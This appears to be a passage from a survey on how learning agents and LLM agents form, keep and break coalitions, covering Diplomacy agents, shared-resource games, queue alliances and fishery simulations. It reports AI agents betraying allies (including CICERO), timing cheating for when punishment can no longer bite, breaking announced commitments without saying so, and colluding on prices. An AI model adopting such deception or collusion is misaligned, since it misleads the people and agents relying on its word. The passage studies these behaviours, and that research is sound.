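The same failure appeared in a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each in their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, shared in a tie. Two players who swap chips can win half each, but a player who receives a chip and gives none back does better. Three independent learners soon stopped giving each other chips and tied, winning a third each.

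The learners used a discount factor of 0.99, so impatience did not cause the failure to ally. But the game has a fixed last turn, and always throwing chips away is an equilibrium from every position. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's moves, the copied learner began to give chips, and the two shared the prize. Independent learners did not learn to reciprocate by themselves.

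Hughes and colleagues then let the agents make contracts. On every turn, each agent could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two agents made matching offers, the software forced both to comply. Two agents with this ability consistently beat a third without it and took half the prize each.

When all three agents could sign contracts, their rewards became erratic as they competed to be in the winning pair, much as players would in the majority game.

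Because forced compliance is drastic, the researchers also tried penalties. An agent that failed to keep its promise within six time steps lost 1 point, which was as much as the whole prize. At first, agents learned not to sign any contracts, because early in training they acted almost at random and broke their promises by accident. The researchers had to push agents into random contracts during training until they learned to keep them. The agents then formed profitable alliances, though they gave away fewer chips than under forced compliance. This shows that fines can hold an alliance together. Competition authorities use fines, along with leniency for members who confess, to break up cartels.

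### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then move simultaneously, and no rule obliges them to keep their promises. At DeepMind, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues used the game to study what happens when agreements stop being binding (*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, 2022). The agents learned to play from human games and reinforcement learning. They negotiated in a simple formal code, by simulating the next turn under possible deals.

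When agreements were binding, agents that negotiated won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate. Other agents, called deviators, could make deals and then break them. The more capable kind assumed that their partner would keep the deal and looked for the response that would benefit them most. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

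One defence was to stop negotiating with any agent that had broken a deal, which reduced the deviators' advantage. A harsher defence worked better. After a betrayal, the victim chose moves for the rest of the game to maximise its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When most players did this, deviators won less often than the agents that punished them.

A deviator can adapt to punishment, though. The researchers tuned one against six punishing agents so that it broke its first deal only when the immediate gain was high and the others were too weak to retaliate. It honoured more than 99 per cent of its agreements. In the games where it cheated, it waited on average until turn 82 of 101 under one negotiating procedure and turn 93 of 110 under the other. It won only 1 to 2 per cent more often than its opponents. The late timing fits the theory, because the threat of punishment loses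 its force when little of the game remains.

Punishing also lowers the punisher's own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishing agents was close to an equilibrium but not in one, so agents that kept learning might gradually stop punishing and start to cheat. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might be needed to prevent this.

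In 2022, Meta presented CICERO, a Diplomacy program that negotiated with people in ordinary English. Meta had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful". The survey *AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of its games and found that it betrayed its allies once an alliance no longer helped it win.

### What language models do differently

The learners of 2020 and 2022 had to discover alliances through training or follow a negotiating procedure researchers had written. An LLM agent can propose an alliance in its first message, with no training for the game, but it seems to break its word far more readily than the tuned deviator did. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose models play the full game in English. They tracked the promises of four models, each of which broke between 35 and 51 per cent. The models kept promises to stay neutral most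 often, but broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to support a partner's units or join an attack.

Some of the broken promises may be due to incompetence. The models often gave orders that the rules did not allow, especially support orders, and a failure to act counted as a broken promise. The count also relied on another language model to decide what had been promised, and repeated judgements agreed only moderately well.

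*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six simple games, each played once, to remove the difficulty of a complex board. The models departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. That figure includes departures that did the group no harm. When a model could profit at the group's expense, it did so 38.4 per cent of the time. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. Game theory also predicts that a self-interested player will cheat when there is no later round in which others can punish it.

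A fairer test of the theory gives the models a future. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Played once, the games led all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, to defect almost every time. The researchers then measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved under different arrangements, where 0 per cent means that everybody defects and 100 per cent that everybody cooperates:

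| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round, no help | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of past play | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

The models drafted and voted on the contracts themselves, and the payments bound those who signed. As in Gifting, enforcement increased cooperation more than the prospect of meeting again did. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models spread and poor performers dropped out, the figure for repeated play rose from 59 to 99 per cent. In the one-round games, the same selection removed what little cooperation there was.

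In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated about equally often whether the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This result does not contradict the discount-factor condition, because with that game's payoffs cooperation can last whenever the chance is at least 0.5, and all three values are above that. The models could have calculated correctly or ignored the number. Telling these explanations apart would require a trial below 0.5 or a direct test of whether a change in circumstances ends collusion among LLM agents. Other researchers have since attempted the direct test.

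## How does a limited shared resource make agents depend on one another?

An agent depends on another when it needs something that the other controls or can use up. These two kinds of dependence have almost opposite effects on coalitions. An agent that needs a partner's skill has a reason to work with that partner, but one that shares a limited supply with others mostly needs them to take less, and it can benefit from their restraint without joining them. Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, similarly divides theories of social interaction into those in which the presence of other agents limits what each can achieve and those in which it adds to it.

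### Needing what another agent controls

The classic account comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relationship, and that one party's power equals the other's dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

In Emerson's theory, B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson didn't give an exact formula, so the theory predicts whether dependence rises or falls, but not by how much. He was writing about people and groups, but the theory also makes sense for software if we measure how much an agent wants something by how much it adds to the agent's payoff.

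Suppose agent A holds the only licence to a weather database, and agents B and C both need the data to forecast crop prices. B depends heavily on A, but A depends only a little on B's fees because it can also sell to C, so A can charge B a high price. Emerson lists four changes that would make such a relationship more equal. B could learn to do without the data, or find another supplier. A could come to value B's business more. Or B and C could form a coalition and negotiate together, which would leave A without an alternative to B. Emerson's example of this last change is organised labour.

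B and C could also weaken A by trading data with each other. Emerson does not count that as a coalition, because each would still deal with A separately. If they do bargain jointly, A can offer B a private discount for dropping C, much as the excluded seller could in the banner contest.

Emerson's theory also predicts that the member who depends on a group least will leave first. This is often the member the group values most, since other groups want them too. Emerson thought that groups keep such people by granting them status, which is easy to do. Software agents have no use for prestige, so a coalition would probably have to give its most capable agent a larger share of the proceeds.

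### Mapping who needs whom

Sichman, Conte and colleagues (1994), in *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks*, proposed a way for software agents to work out which other agents they depend on. An agent's dependence network lists its goals, its plans for reaching each goal, the actions in those plans that it can't perform, and the agents that can perform them.

Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the formal definitions. Agent i depends on agent j for a goal g if i has that goal, cannot carry out any of its plans for g alone, and has at least one plan that needs an action j can perform and i cannot. Write this as dep(i, j, g). A pair of agents can then stand in three relations:

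- **One-sided dependence:** dep(i, j, g) holds, but j does not depend on i for anything.
- **Mutual dependence:** dep(i, j, g) and dep(j, i, g) both hold, so the two need each other for the same goal.
- **Reciprocal dependence:** dep(i, j, g) and dep(j, i, h) both hold, where g and h are different goals.

Sichman illustrates reciprocal and one-sided dependence with a simulated research laboratory. A telecommunications expert has to review a paper on signal processing, and a signal-processing expert has to review one on telecommunications. Each can do the analysis the other needs, so their dependence is reciprocal and they should trade. A third researcher needs someone to typeset an article. Both experts could do it, but neither needs anything from the third researcher, so the dependence is one-sided and the third researcher has nothing to bargain with.

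In this theory, mutual dependence leads to cooperation and reciprocal dependence leads to exchange. Sichman recommends looking for a partner with the same goal, because that partner gains from doing its share. In an exchange, the agent that acts second may already have what it wanted and so have no reason to give anything in return, which is why players in the Gifting game kept their chips. Sichman's agents never lie, and their coalitions dissolve once the task is finished. The model therefore explains why agents would form a coalition better than it explains whether they would keep to it when tempted to cheat.

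The definitions cover actions and also resources, such as a dictionary that one agent could lend to another. But they assume that some agent controls the resource. That assumption doesn't hold for an open fishery, which nobody controls even though every user can leave less for the rest.

### Sharing a common pool

Open fisheries, lakes, forests and groundwater are common-pool resources. Drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's definition, Ordaz writes in *On the Complex Management of Common-Pool Resources* that keeping people out of them is difficult but not impossible. A shared computer behaves the same way if each new job slows the others.

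Suppose n users draw on such a pool. User i takes xᵢ, the total is X, and each unit taken brings a net return of 1 − X, so heavier use makes every unit less valuable. User i therefore earns

xᵢ(1 − X).

If the other users take a total of Y, user i chooses xᵢ to maximise xᵢ(1 − Y − xᵢ). The best choice is xᵢ = (1 − Y)/2, which equals the return per unit, 1 − X. The same is true of every user, so each takes 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)².

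Now let k of the users act as one. The pool then has n − k + 1 independent decision-makers, and each of them, including the coalition, earns 1/(n − k + 2)². The coalition has to divide its earnings among k members. With five users, the results are:

| Users acting together | Coalition's total | Same users' total if all five act alone | Each member | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
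| 3 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.050 | – |

Groups of two or three lose by uniting, a group of four breaks even, and only a group of all five gains. A pair loses because the outsiders take more when it cuts back. When everybody acts alone, the pair's two members take 0.333 between them and the other three users take 0.5. If the others kept to 0.5, the pair would do best to cut its take to 0.25, which would raise its earnings from 0.056 to 0.063. But when the pair takes less, each unit becomes more valuable, so the outsiders increase their use. In the new equilibrium, the pair takes 0.2 and the outsiders take 0.6, so the outsiders' increase offsets three-quarters of the pair's 0.133 reduction.

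When all five users unite, they cut their total take from 0.833 to 0.5, and each earns 0.05 instead of 0.028. But a user that leaves earns 0.111 if the other four stay together. The next user to leave would also gain, earning 0.063 instead of 0.028, and so would each one after that until no coalition remained. Like the water cartel, this coalition exists, but its members gain by leaving.

With only two users, the agreement holds because each earns 0.125 by cooperating and 0.111 by acting alone. A user that leaves can't benefit from its former partner's restraint, because the partner has no one left to cooperate with and stops limiting its own use.

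No larger coalition passes this test. If members share equally, a member of a coalition of k prefers to stay only if

k ≤ ((n − k + 3)/(n − k + 2))².

The right-hand side is 2.25 when every user belongs to the coalition and at most 1.78 otherwise. A coalition of two therefore meets the condition only when there are no other users, and a coalition of three or more never meets it.

### Mergers, fisheries and environmental agreements

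The same algebra describes identical firms that choose how much to produce, with 1 − X as the profit per unit. In *Losses from Merger*, Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980) showed that a merger in such a market loses money unless it includes at least 80 per cent of the firms. They first noticed such losses in a computer model of the world oil market, and published the result as *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983). A merger of four firms out of five just breaks even, and in an industry of any other size the share has to be higher than 80 per cent. Outsiders profit from the restraint of merged firms as they do from that of fishing fleets, although the firms' restraint hurts their customers and the fleets' restraint protects the fish.

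*Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations* (Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues, 2008) models countries that share a fish stock. More fishing leaves fewer fish, so each day's work brings in a smaller catch. Once the stock settles, a fleet's profit is proportional to eᵢ(1 − b − E), where eᵢ is that fleet's effort in suitable units, E is the total effort and b measures the cost of fishing. This is the pool above with 1 − b in place of 1.

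They judged coalitions by two conditions that economists had devised in 1983 for price cartels. A coalition S has internal stability if no member gains by leaving it, and external stability if no outsider gains by joining:

Vᵢ(S) ≥ Vᵢ(S without i) for every member i, and Vⱼ(S) ≥ Vⱼ(S with j) for every outsider j,

where V is an agent's payoff. Like the test for a Nash-stable partition, this one considers only moves by a single agent.

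When fleets are identical, an agreement is stable only if exactly two countries fish the stock and both join. Cooperation becomes harder as the number of users grows, but also more valuable. In the pool above, full cooperation raises total earnings by an eighth with two users and by 80 per cent with five, and roughly triples them with ten.

Countries that cut pollution have the same problem, since everyone benefits from cleaner air. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, review models with identical countries and report that stable agreements have at most two members, or four if the coalition can commit to its emissions before the others choose theirs. Moving first also helps in the five-user pool, where four users form a stable group if they can announce their take and stick to it. A member earns 0.031 and would get 0.028 by leaving, while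 the outsider earns 0.063 and would get 0.05 by joining. Members gain little, however, because each would have earned 0.028 with no coalition.

### What a deserter expects

These results assume that the remaining members stay together when one leaves, and whether a coalition is stable can depend on that assumption. *The core of an economy with a common pool resource* (Funaki and Yamato, 1999) shows that the core of a common-pool game always contains at least one division of the payoff if a group that leaves expects the worst from the others, but may be empty if it expects the best. In the five-user pool, a user that thinks the other four would split up expects to earn 0.028 by leaving, so it stays for its 0.05. If it thinks they would stay together, it expects to earn 0.111 and leaves.

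Kóczy (2002), in *A Note on Funaki and Yamato's Tragedy of the Commons*, thought both expectations too extreme and asked what the remaining users would choose. In one example, four people fish together and earn 0.159 each. If one leaves and the other three stay together, the deserter earns 0.209 and the others earn 0.070 each. If another left, the last two would also split up, and each of the three would earn only 0.056. The three therefore stay together, and the first deserter profits. Total fishing effort then almost quadruples, but the catch grows by only about a third. Kóczy found that cooperation among four could survive under other assumptions about how the catch depends on effort.

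In the simple pool, after one user leaves a group of three or four, the others would earn more by splitting up than by staying together. A user that foresees this will stay, so the usual test of internal stability may understate how stable small groups are. With five users, the remaining four earn 0.028 each either way. With six or more, the remaining users would earn less by splitting up, so a threat to do so is hard to believe.

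### When users hold together

Repeated play can sustain an agreement if users punish overuse. If four of the five users keep to the agreed 0.1 each, the fifth earns the most in that round by taking 0.3, which gives it 0.09 instead of 0.05. If the others then return permanently to independent use, overuse benefits the fifth only if its discount factor is below 0.64.

Repetition alone does not make large coalitions stable. *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) analyses a fishery that countries exploit indefinitely. Each country catches a fixed fraction of the current stock, regardless of who overfished in the past. With ordinary discounting, where a payoff counts for less with every further round of delay, no coalition of more than two countries is stable when all countries choose at the same time. Ordinary impatience makes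 cooperation harder, but a strong bias towards the present, which makes every future payoff count for much less than today's, can make a coalition of all the countries stable.

Excluding outsiders is a more direct remedy. If the five users could shut out anyone who left, a deserter would get nothing, so nobody would leave. But if any three users could shut out the other two, they would be tempted to do so, because they would earn 0.083 each instead of 0.05. This is the majority game again, which has an empty core, so exclusion protects the coalition only if the rules also fix who belongs to it. Exclusion is also difficult to enforce. A 1995 United Nations agreement reserves many high-seas fish stocks for countries that join a regional organisation or follow its rules. Pintassilgo and colleagues report that other countries' boats have often fished these stocks anyway, and that members were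 unsure what they could do about it.

Differences between users can help a coalition hold together if the users can pay one another. Pintassilgo and colleagues point out that some way of sharing the proceeds will keep every member in if the coalition earns at least the sum of what its members could each get by leaving. Five identical users would need 5 × 0.111, or 0.556, but the pool yields only 0.25. Three identical users would need 0.333, which is still too much. If two of the three have an extra cost of 0.2 per unit, however, the coalition can have the third user do all the harvesting and earn 0.25. The third user could get 0.16 by leaving and the other two 0.04 each, a total of 0.24. The coalition can therefore pay everyone enough to stay and have 0.01 left over.

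Pintassilgo and colleagues simulated 50,000 draws of fishing costs and found that the more the costs varied, the more of the possible gain stable coalitions achieved. Even so, a stable agreement among all the fishing countries was likely only when there were two or three of them. Diamantoudi and colleagues studied countries that differ in how much pollution harms them, using a model in which coalition members cannot compensate one another. These differences never made the stable coalition larger, and strong differences left only agreements among countries of the same type. Other studies in their review disagree about whether differences help, and several found that they help only when members pay one another.

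Real communities often do better than these models predict. Ostrom accepted that people can ruin a shared resource, but rejected the idea that only government control or private ownership can save it. According to Ordaz, Ostrom described groups that had avoided overuse on their own, and found that the number of users was one of the crucial conditions. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, participants who could talk to one another achieved much better results, even when they could not punish one another. Standard game theory does not predict this, because talking does not change the payoffs.

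Ordaz also describes how two places in Mexico manage water. In parts of Oaxaca, indigenous communities appoint a committee that monitors wells and punishes waste with fines, supply cuts or even physical punishment. Researchers found that communities with traditional government provided local services, including water, better than equally poor communities run by political parties. The two kinds of community differ in more than their penalties, so the comparison does not show that punishment improved the services. At Tamul, in San Luis Potosí, sugar-cane growers took so much river water that a waterfall tourist boatmen depend on ran dry. The growers and boatmen agreed to suspend irrigation during holidays and take turns at other times, but unauthorised diversions continued.

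### When dependence binds and when it divides

Dependence binds agents together when leaving would mean losing something they can't get elsewhere. The two experts in Sichman's laboratory will keep trading reviews for as long as neither can find another reviewer. An open pool divides its users because an agent that leaves the coalition keeps its access to the pool and also gains from the restraint of those who stay. Changing who controls the resource can turn one kind of dependence into the other. If each of the five users held a permit to take 0.1 and could sell it, anyone who wanted to take more would have to buy the right from another user. They would then depend on one another in much the way Emerson described, though somebody would still have to enforce the permits.

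## What happens when AI agents compete for a scarce resource?

In experiments up to late 2026, scarcity had no consistent effect on whether AI agents formed groups. Cooperation depended more on whether the agents could talk, whether they could do one another favours, and what goal the researchers had given them. The results are hard to compare because most of the experiments never vary the amount of the resource. Some researchers also call agents a group when they merely behave alike, which is not enough to make a coalition.

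### Groups of similar agents

Suppose seven devices share a wireless channel that can carry only a few of them at once, and none of them is given the limit. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) simulated this problem with seven agents running small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, each with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson tested every capacity C from 1 to 6, running 500 rounds from each of 20 random starting points.

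In each round, an agent either requests the channel or holds back. Its language model reads how many agents made requests in recent rounds, such as 3, 1, 2 and 4, and predicts the next number. Separate code turns this prediction into q, the probability that demand will be no more than C. The agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and it requests the channel with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

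An agent with p = 1 follows its model, making a request when the model predicts spare capacity. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite. If requests stay within capacity, agents that made one get +1 and those that held back get −1. If requests exceed capacity, the payoffs reverse.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Language models | Does p adapt? | Do agents form groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
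| 1 | Identical, with random requests at a rate of C/7 | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Groups formed only at level 5, because Johnson had added a mechanism to produce them. All seven agents start in one group, and each builds up loyalty to it depending on how well they perform together. When an agent's loyalty falls too low, the mechanism moves the agent to the group whose dispositions are most like its own. Within about 50 rounds, the agents typically divided into groups of 3, 3 and 1. The three GPT-2 agents, which had started with high values of p, formed one group, and three agents with low values formed another. The seventh, which had started at 0.5, remained alone. The division largely held, even though demand for the channel kept changing. Johnson describes these groups as spontaneous, but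 acknowledges it is an open question whether agents would form them without the added mechanism.

Grouping reduced overloads when channel capacity was scarce and increased them when it was plentiful. In a version with 15 agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when the channel could carry 6 agents and raised it by 8.9 points when it could carry 10. The effect reversed at a capacity of about half the number of agents.

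In Johnson's explanation, groups limit how many agents act together. Suppose each group acts as one and tosses its own fair coin to decide whether to make requests. The variance of demand, which measures how widely it swings, is then a quarter of the sum of the squared group sizes. For groups of 3, 3 and 1, that sum is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. It would be 7² = 49 if all seven agents acted together, and 7 if they all acted independently.

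This arithmetic explains the size of the surges better than how often overloads happen. With a capacity of 2, seven agents that all follow one coin toss overload the channel in half of all rounds. Two groups of three, each with its own coin, overload it in three-quarters of rounds, since either group is enough. The evidence that grouping makes overloads rarer under scarcity therefore comes from the simulation, not from this arithmetic. The harm under abundance is easier to explain. With a capacity of 5, the two groups of three cause an overload whenever both make requests, which is a quarter of the time, while seven independent agents would do so in only about 6 per cent of rounds.

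Under scarcity, the simple level 1 agents caused the fewest overloads. But they had an advantage because Johnson had matched their request rate to the capacity, which the other agents did not know.

Johnson also reports that some agents did very well under scarcity. At level 5 with a capacity of 1, agents that followed their models' predictions won 84.2 per cent of the time, even though the channel was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds. An agent also wins by holding back during an overload, and the figures imply that these agents won that way, rather than by capturing the channel, in at least three-quarters of all rounds.

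### Larger models and crowded queues

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested larger commercial models in the same kind of game, known as the El Farol bar problem after a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. Three or four agents played for 30 to 100 rounds. They knew the capacity and the number of players but could not communicate.

When four agents shared a resource with a capacity of two, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and small models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had decided whether to make a request by tossing a coin, the expected rate would have been 31.25 per cent, because at least three of the four make a request in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes.

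Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning makes the agents' choices move together. If each of N agents makes a request with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With four agents, a correlation of 0.2 would increase the variance by 60 per cent. But in some of the other runs, agents told to be optimistic seem to have failed mainly because they made requests too often. Three of them overloaded a capacity of one in 89 per cent of rounds, although their choices were almost uncorrelated. Three agents that each independently made a request four times out of five would do about as badly. Three agents told to be cautious caused overloads in only 25 per cent of rounds.

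The "tribes" that the paper reports are types of agent, not alliances. An algorithm sorted 154 agents from 43 separate runs into three types, using measures such as how often they made requests and how long they went without success, so two agents could belong to the same type without ever having played each other. The comparison between large and small models is also weak, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, because the runs may have differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added.

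Communication and framing may matter more than model size. Mori and Johnson describe an earlier experiment by Takata and colleagues in which 20 LLM agents could talk to one another. The agents formed social groups, and attendance at their simulated bar settled slightly above capacity. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also found cooperation in a game about allocating network resources, where the prompts covered several rounds and presented the game as one in which players could gain together.

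Anthropic saw a far more extreme case of crowding when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic thinks this happened because copies of one model tend to choose the same tactic in the same situation. Similar agents colluded in its pricing test, where they could keep a price high just by matching it. Agents in a queue have to take turns, so identical behaviour doesn't help. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they could agree on rules. The test had no comparison run with ample bandwidth, so it can't show whether scarcity itself kept the agents from cooperating.

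### Trading places in a queue

An alliance did form when agents could move one another up a queue. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents A, B and C competed for a single graphics processor. Each agent's job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of computing cost 30 dollars an hour, and later hours cost 150. Each agent started with 180 dollars, exactly enough for a first stage at the lower price, and earned 500 dollars for completing that stage. A second stage at the higher price cost 600 dollars, so an agent could finish its job only by running both stages within the first 20 hours.

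The agents started in the order A, B, C, and an agent that completed a stage went to the back of the queue. It could also "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front. The possible results follow from the hours available:

| Order of stages | Cheap hours used | Agents that finish |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (no guarantees) | 18 | None |
| A, C, A, C | 20 | A and C |
| A, C, A | 16 | A |

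Without guarantees, all three agents complete their first stage and then get stuck, because two cheap hours are not enough for any of them to complete the second. At most two agents can finish, and only if they help each other.

Over six trials, A guaranteed C in four and never guaranteed B, while C guaranteed A in four and B in two. A may not have preferred C, since B was already next in the queue and, as A pointed out, guaranteeing it would have changed nothing. The same action could be an offer of alliance or an attempt to cause trouble. Some of A's explanations mentioned "creating an ally", but in others A said that its own profit would be the same either way and that the move would disrupt its competitors.

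When guarantees were free, A and C tended to help each other until both had finished, leaving B with nothing. This resembles the banner contest, but B was in a weaker position than the excluded seller because only an agent that had just completed a stage could guarantee another. While A and C kept passing each other the front place, B could not offer either of them a guarantee. A rule that prevents the excluded agent from making offers can thus protect an alliance that rival offers would otherwise break.

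Charging 80 dollars for each guarantee made the alliance temporary. A paid to help C, and C paid to help A finish. A then had nothing to gain from paying again, so it stopped, and C never completed its job. When guarantees were free, A had also gained nothing from the last favour, but giving it had cost A nothing. The fee gave A a reason to leave once it had what it needed, much as the last round does in a repeated game.

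Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolies with the fee, but under their own rules B was no better off. Only four cheap hours remained, too few for B's first stage, and it could not afford the higher price. The fee broke up the alliance and reduced finished jobs from two to one. Scarcity probably made the alliance worthwhile, since with 30 cheap hours all three agents could have finished without any guarantees. Huang and colleagues varied the fee but not the number of cheap hours, and they ran only six trials.

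### Helping agents that run out

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) varied the supply. They gave five agents, running language models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, a stock of energy. Generating text used it up, especially for the larger models, and answering exam questions correctly earned more. If two agents answered the same question correctly, they split the reward. An agent with no energy shut down until another agent donated some. They ran each version five times, for 30 rounds each time, with either 12 or 6 questions available per round.

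The agents' instructions affected donations much more than the number of questions did. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated, whether there were 12 questions or 6. When agents were told to maximise the group's total, donations made up 29 per cent of the most generous agent's actions with 12 questions and 24 per cent with 6. Scarcity was mild even with 6 questions, because each of the five agents could still choose a different one.

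In the 12-question version, almost all the donations went to the two largest models, which used the most energy. The donations kept those models running longer, but some of the smaller donors shut down, and no agent earned more energy than it spent. The agents were following an instruction to help the group, so their donations are weak evidence that self-interested agents would form an alliance.

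When scarcity made the agents compete, the number of times that several of them chose the same question rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run. Stopping them from recommending actions to one another had a larger effect, raising the figure to 21 even though 12 questions were available. Competition led to little open hostility. When Hansen and colleagues let agents use a small amount of energy to make a question worthless, one agent did so four times across all the runs, and the others never did.

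### Sharing a lake

The best-known test of whether a group of LLM agents can preserve a resource is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each.

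Unlike in the five-user pool in the previous section, overuse here also reduces future supply, because fish caught now cannot breed. If the other four agents take 10 tons each, an agent that empties the lake in the first month gets 60 tons, but it would get 120 by holding back for a year. Even so, most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested ruined the lake, or the equivalent pasture or river. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, while the weakest models never preserved it beyond the first month.

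Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. Letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 per cent in the original experiment. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets a harder test, in which agents see the size of the pool and everyone's past catches but can't exchange messages.

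An established agreement can fail when a new agent joins. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The fish stock lasted the full year in 33.3 per cent of runs, and the average catch fell from 66 tons to about 35. In one successful run, the original four, who could not exclude the newcomer, persuaded it to take less. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent an even greater advantage, the right to take everything left in the pool, so the others depend on its restraint.

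Leaders can help a group limit its use of a resource even when they can't enforce the limit. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, ran a version of the fishery with eight agents and six rounds. Candidates proposed plans, the other agents elected one of them, and each agent then chose its catch in private. Across several models, groups with elected leaders lasted more than twice as long as those without. Leaderless GPT-4o agents never reached the sixth round with the lake intact, while those that held elections and were instructed to be truthful did so in 63 per cent of runs.

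Elections may matter less than the leader's goals. Under the same instructions, a single permanent leader whose goals included the group's catch as well as its own preserved the lake in 90 per cent of runs, while one with a competitive personality never did.

Agents don't need language to preserve the lake. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained simple reinforcement learners on the same fishery. In one version, the lake survived the year and the agents caught an average of 113 tons each, though they shared the catch unequally. The Kant-Q algorithm learns a single action for all the agents, and each caught the full 120 tons. Since no agent could act differently from the others, this does not test whether they would keep an agreement they could break.

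### Voting members out

A resource's collapse shows that agents failed to cooperate only if restraint could have saved it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) therefore compares how LLM agents use a shared energy supply with what a central planner could sustain. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made the GovSim lake too small to support all five agents. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. In the scarcest version, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units, enough for four agents.

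Rehm also let the agents write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, redistribute savings or expel members. Eight models played each version five times, with and without lawmaking. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expelled agents did not count as starved.

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
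|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement with plentiful fish may be due to chance, as it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. Self-government hardly helped when there were too few fish.

Any three agents could have formed an exclusive coalition by voting out the other two, as in the five-user pool. Agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. In the scarcest version, they drafted 118 laws that would have removed named members. Of these, 91 would have removed at least two, although the lake could still feed four agents. Only one of the 91 passed. Agents voted for such laws 18 per cent of the time when the laws would have spared them.

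This reluctance depended heavily on how the ballot described the removal. Rehm put variants of one law to the same eight models. They approved it 8.3 per cent of the time when the ballot named an agent who would be removed at once, and 54.7 per cent when it named no one and the removal would come later. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not missed it.

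Two changes helped the groups survive the scarcest version, each raising the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. When the models reasoned at length before proposing laws and voting, all 11 successful runs involved removing members. Starting the group with a shared reserve of 100 units also produced 11 successful runs, but all five agents remained in 10 of them. The agents almost stopped proposing expulsions when they had this reserve, which suggests that the shortage had been driving those proposals.

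## Can a population keep changing when its rules stay fixed?

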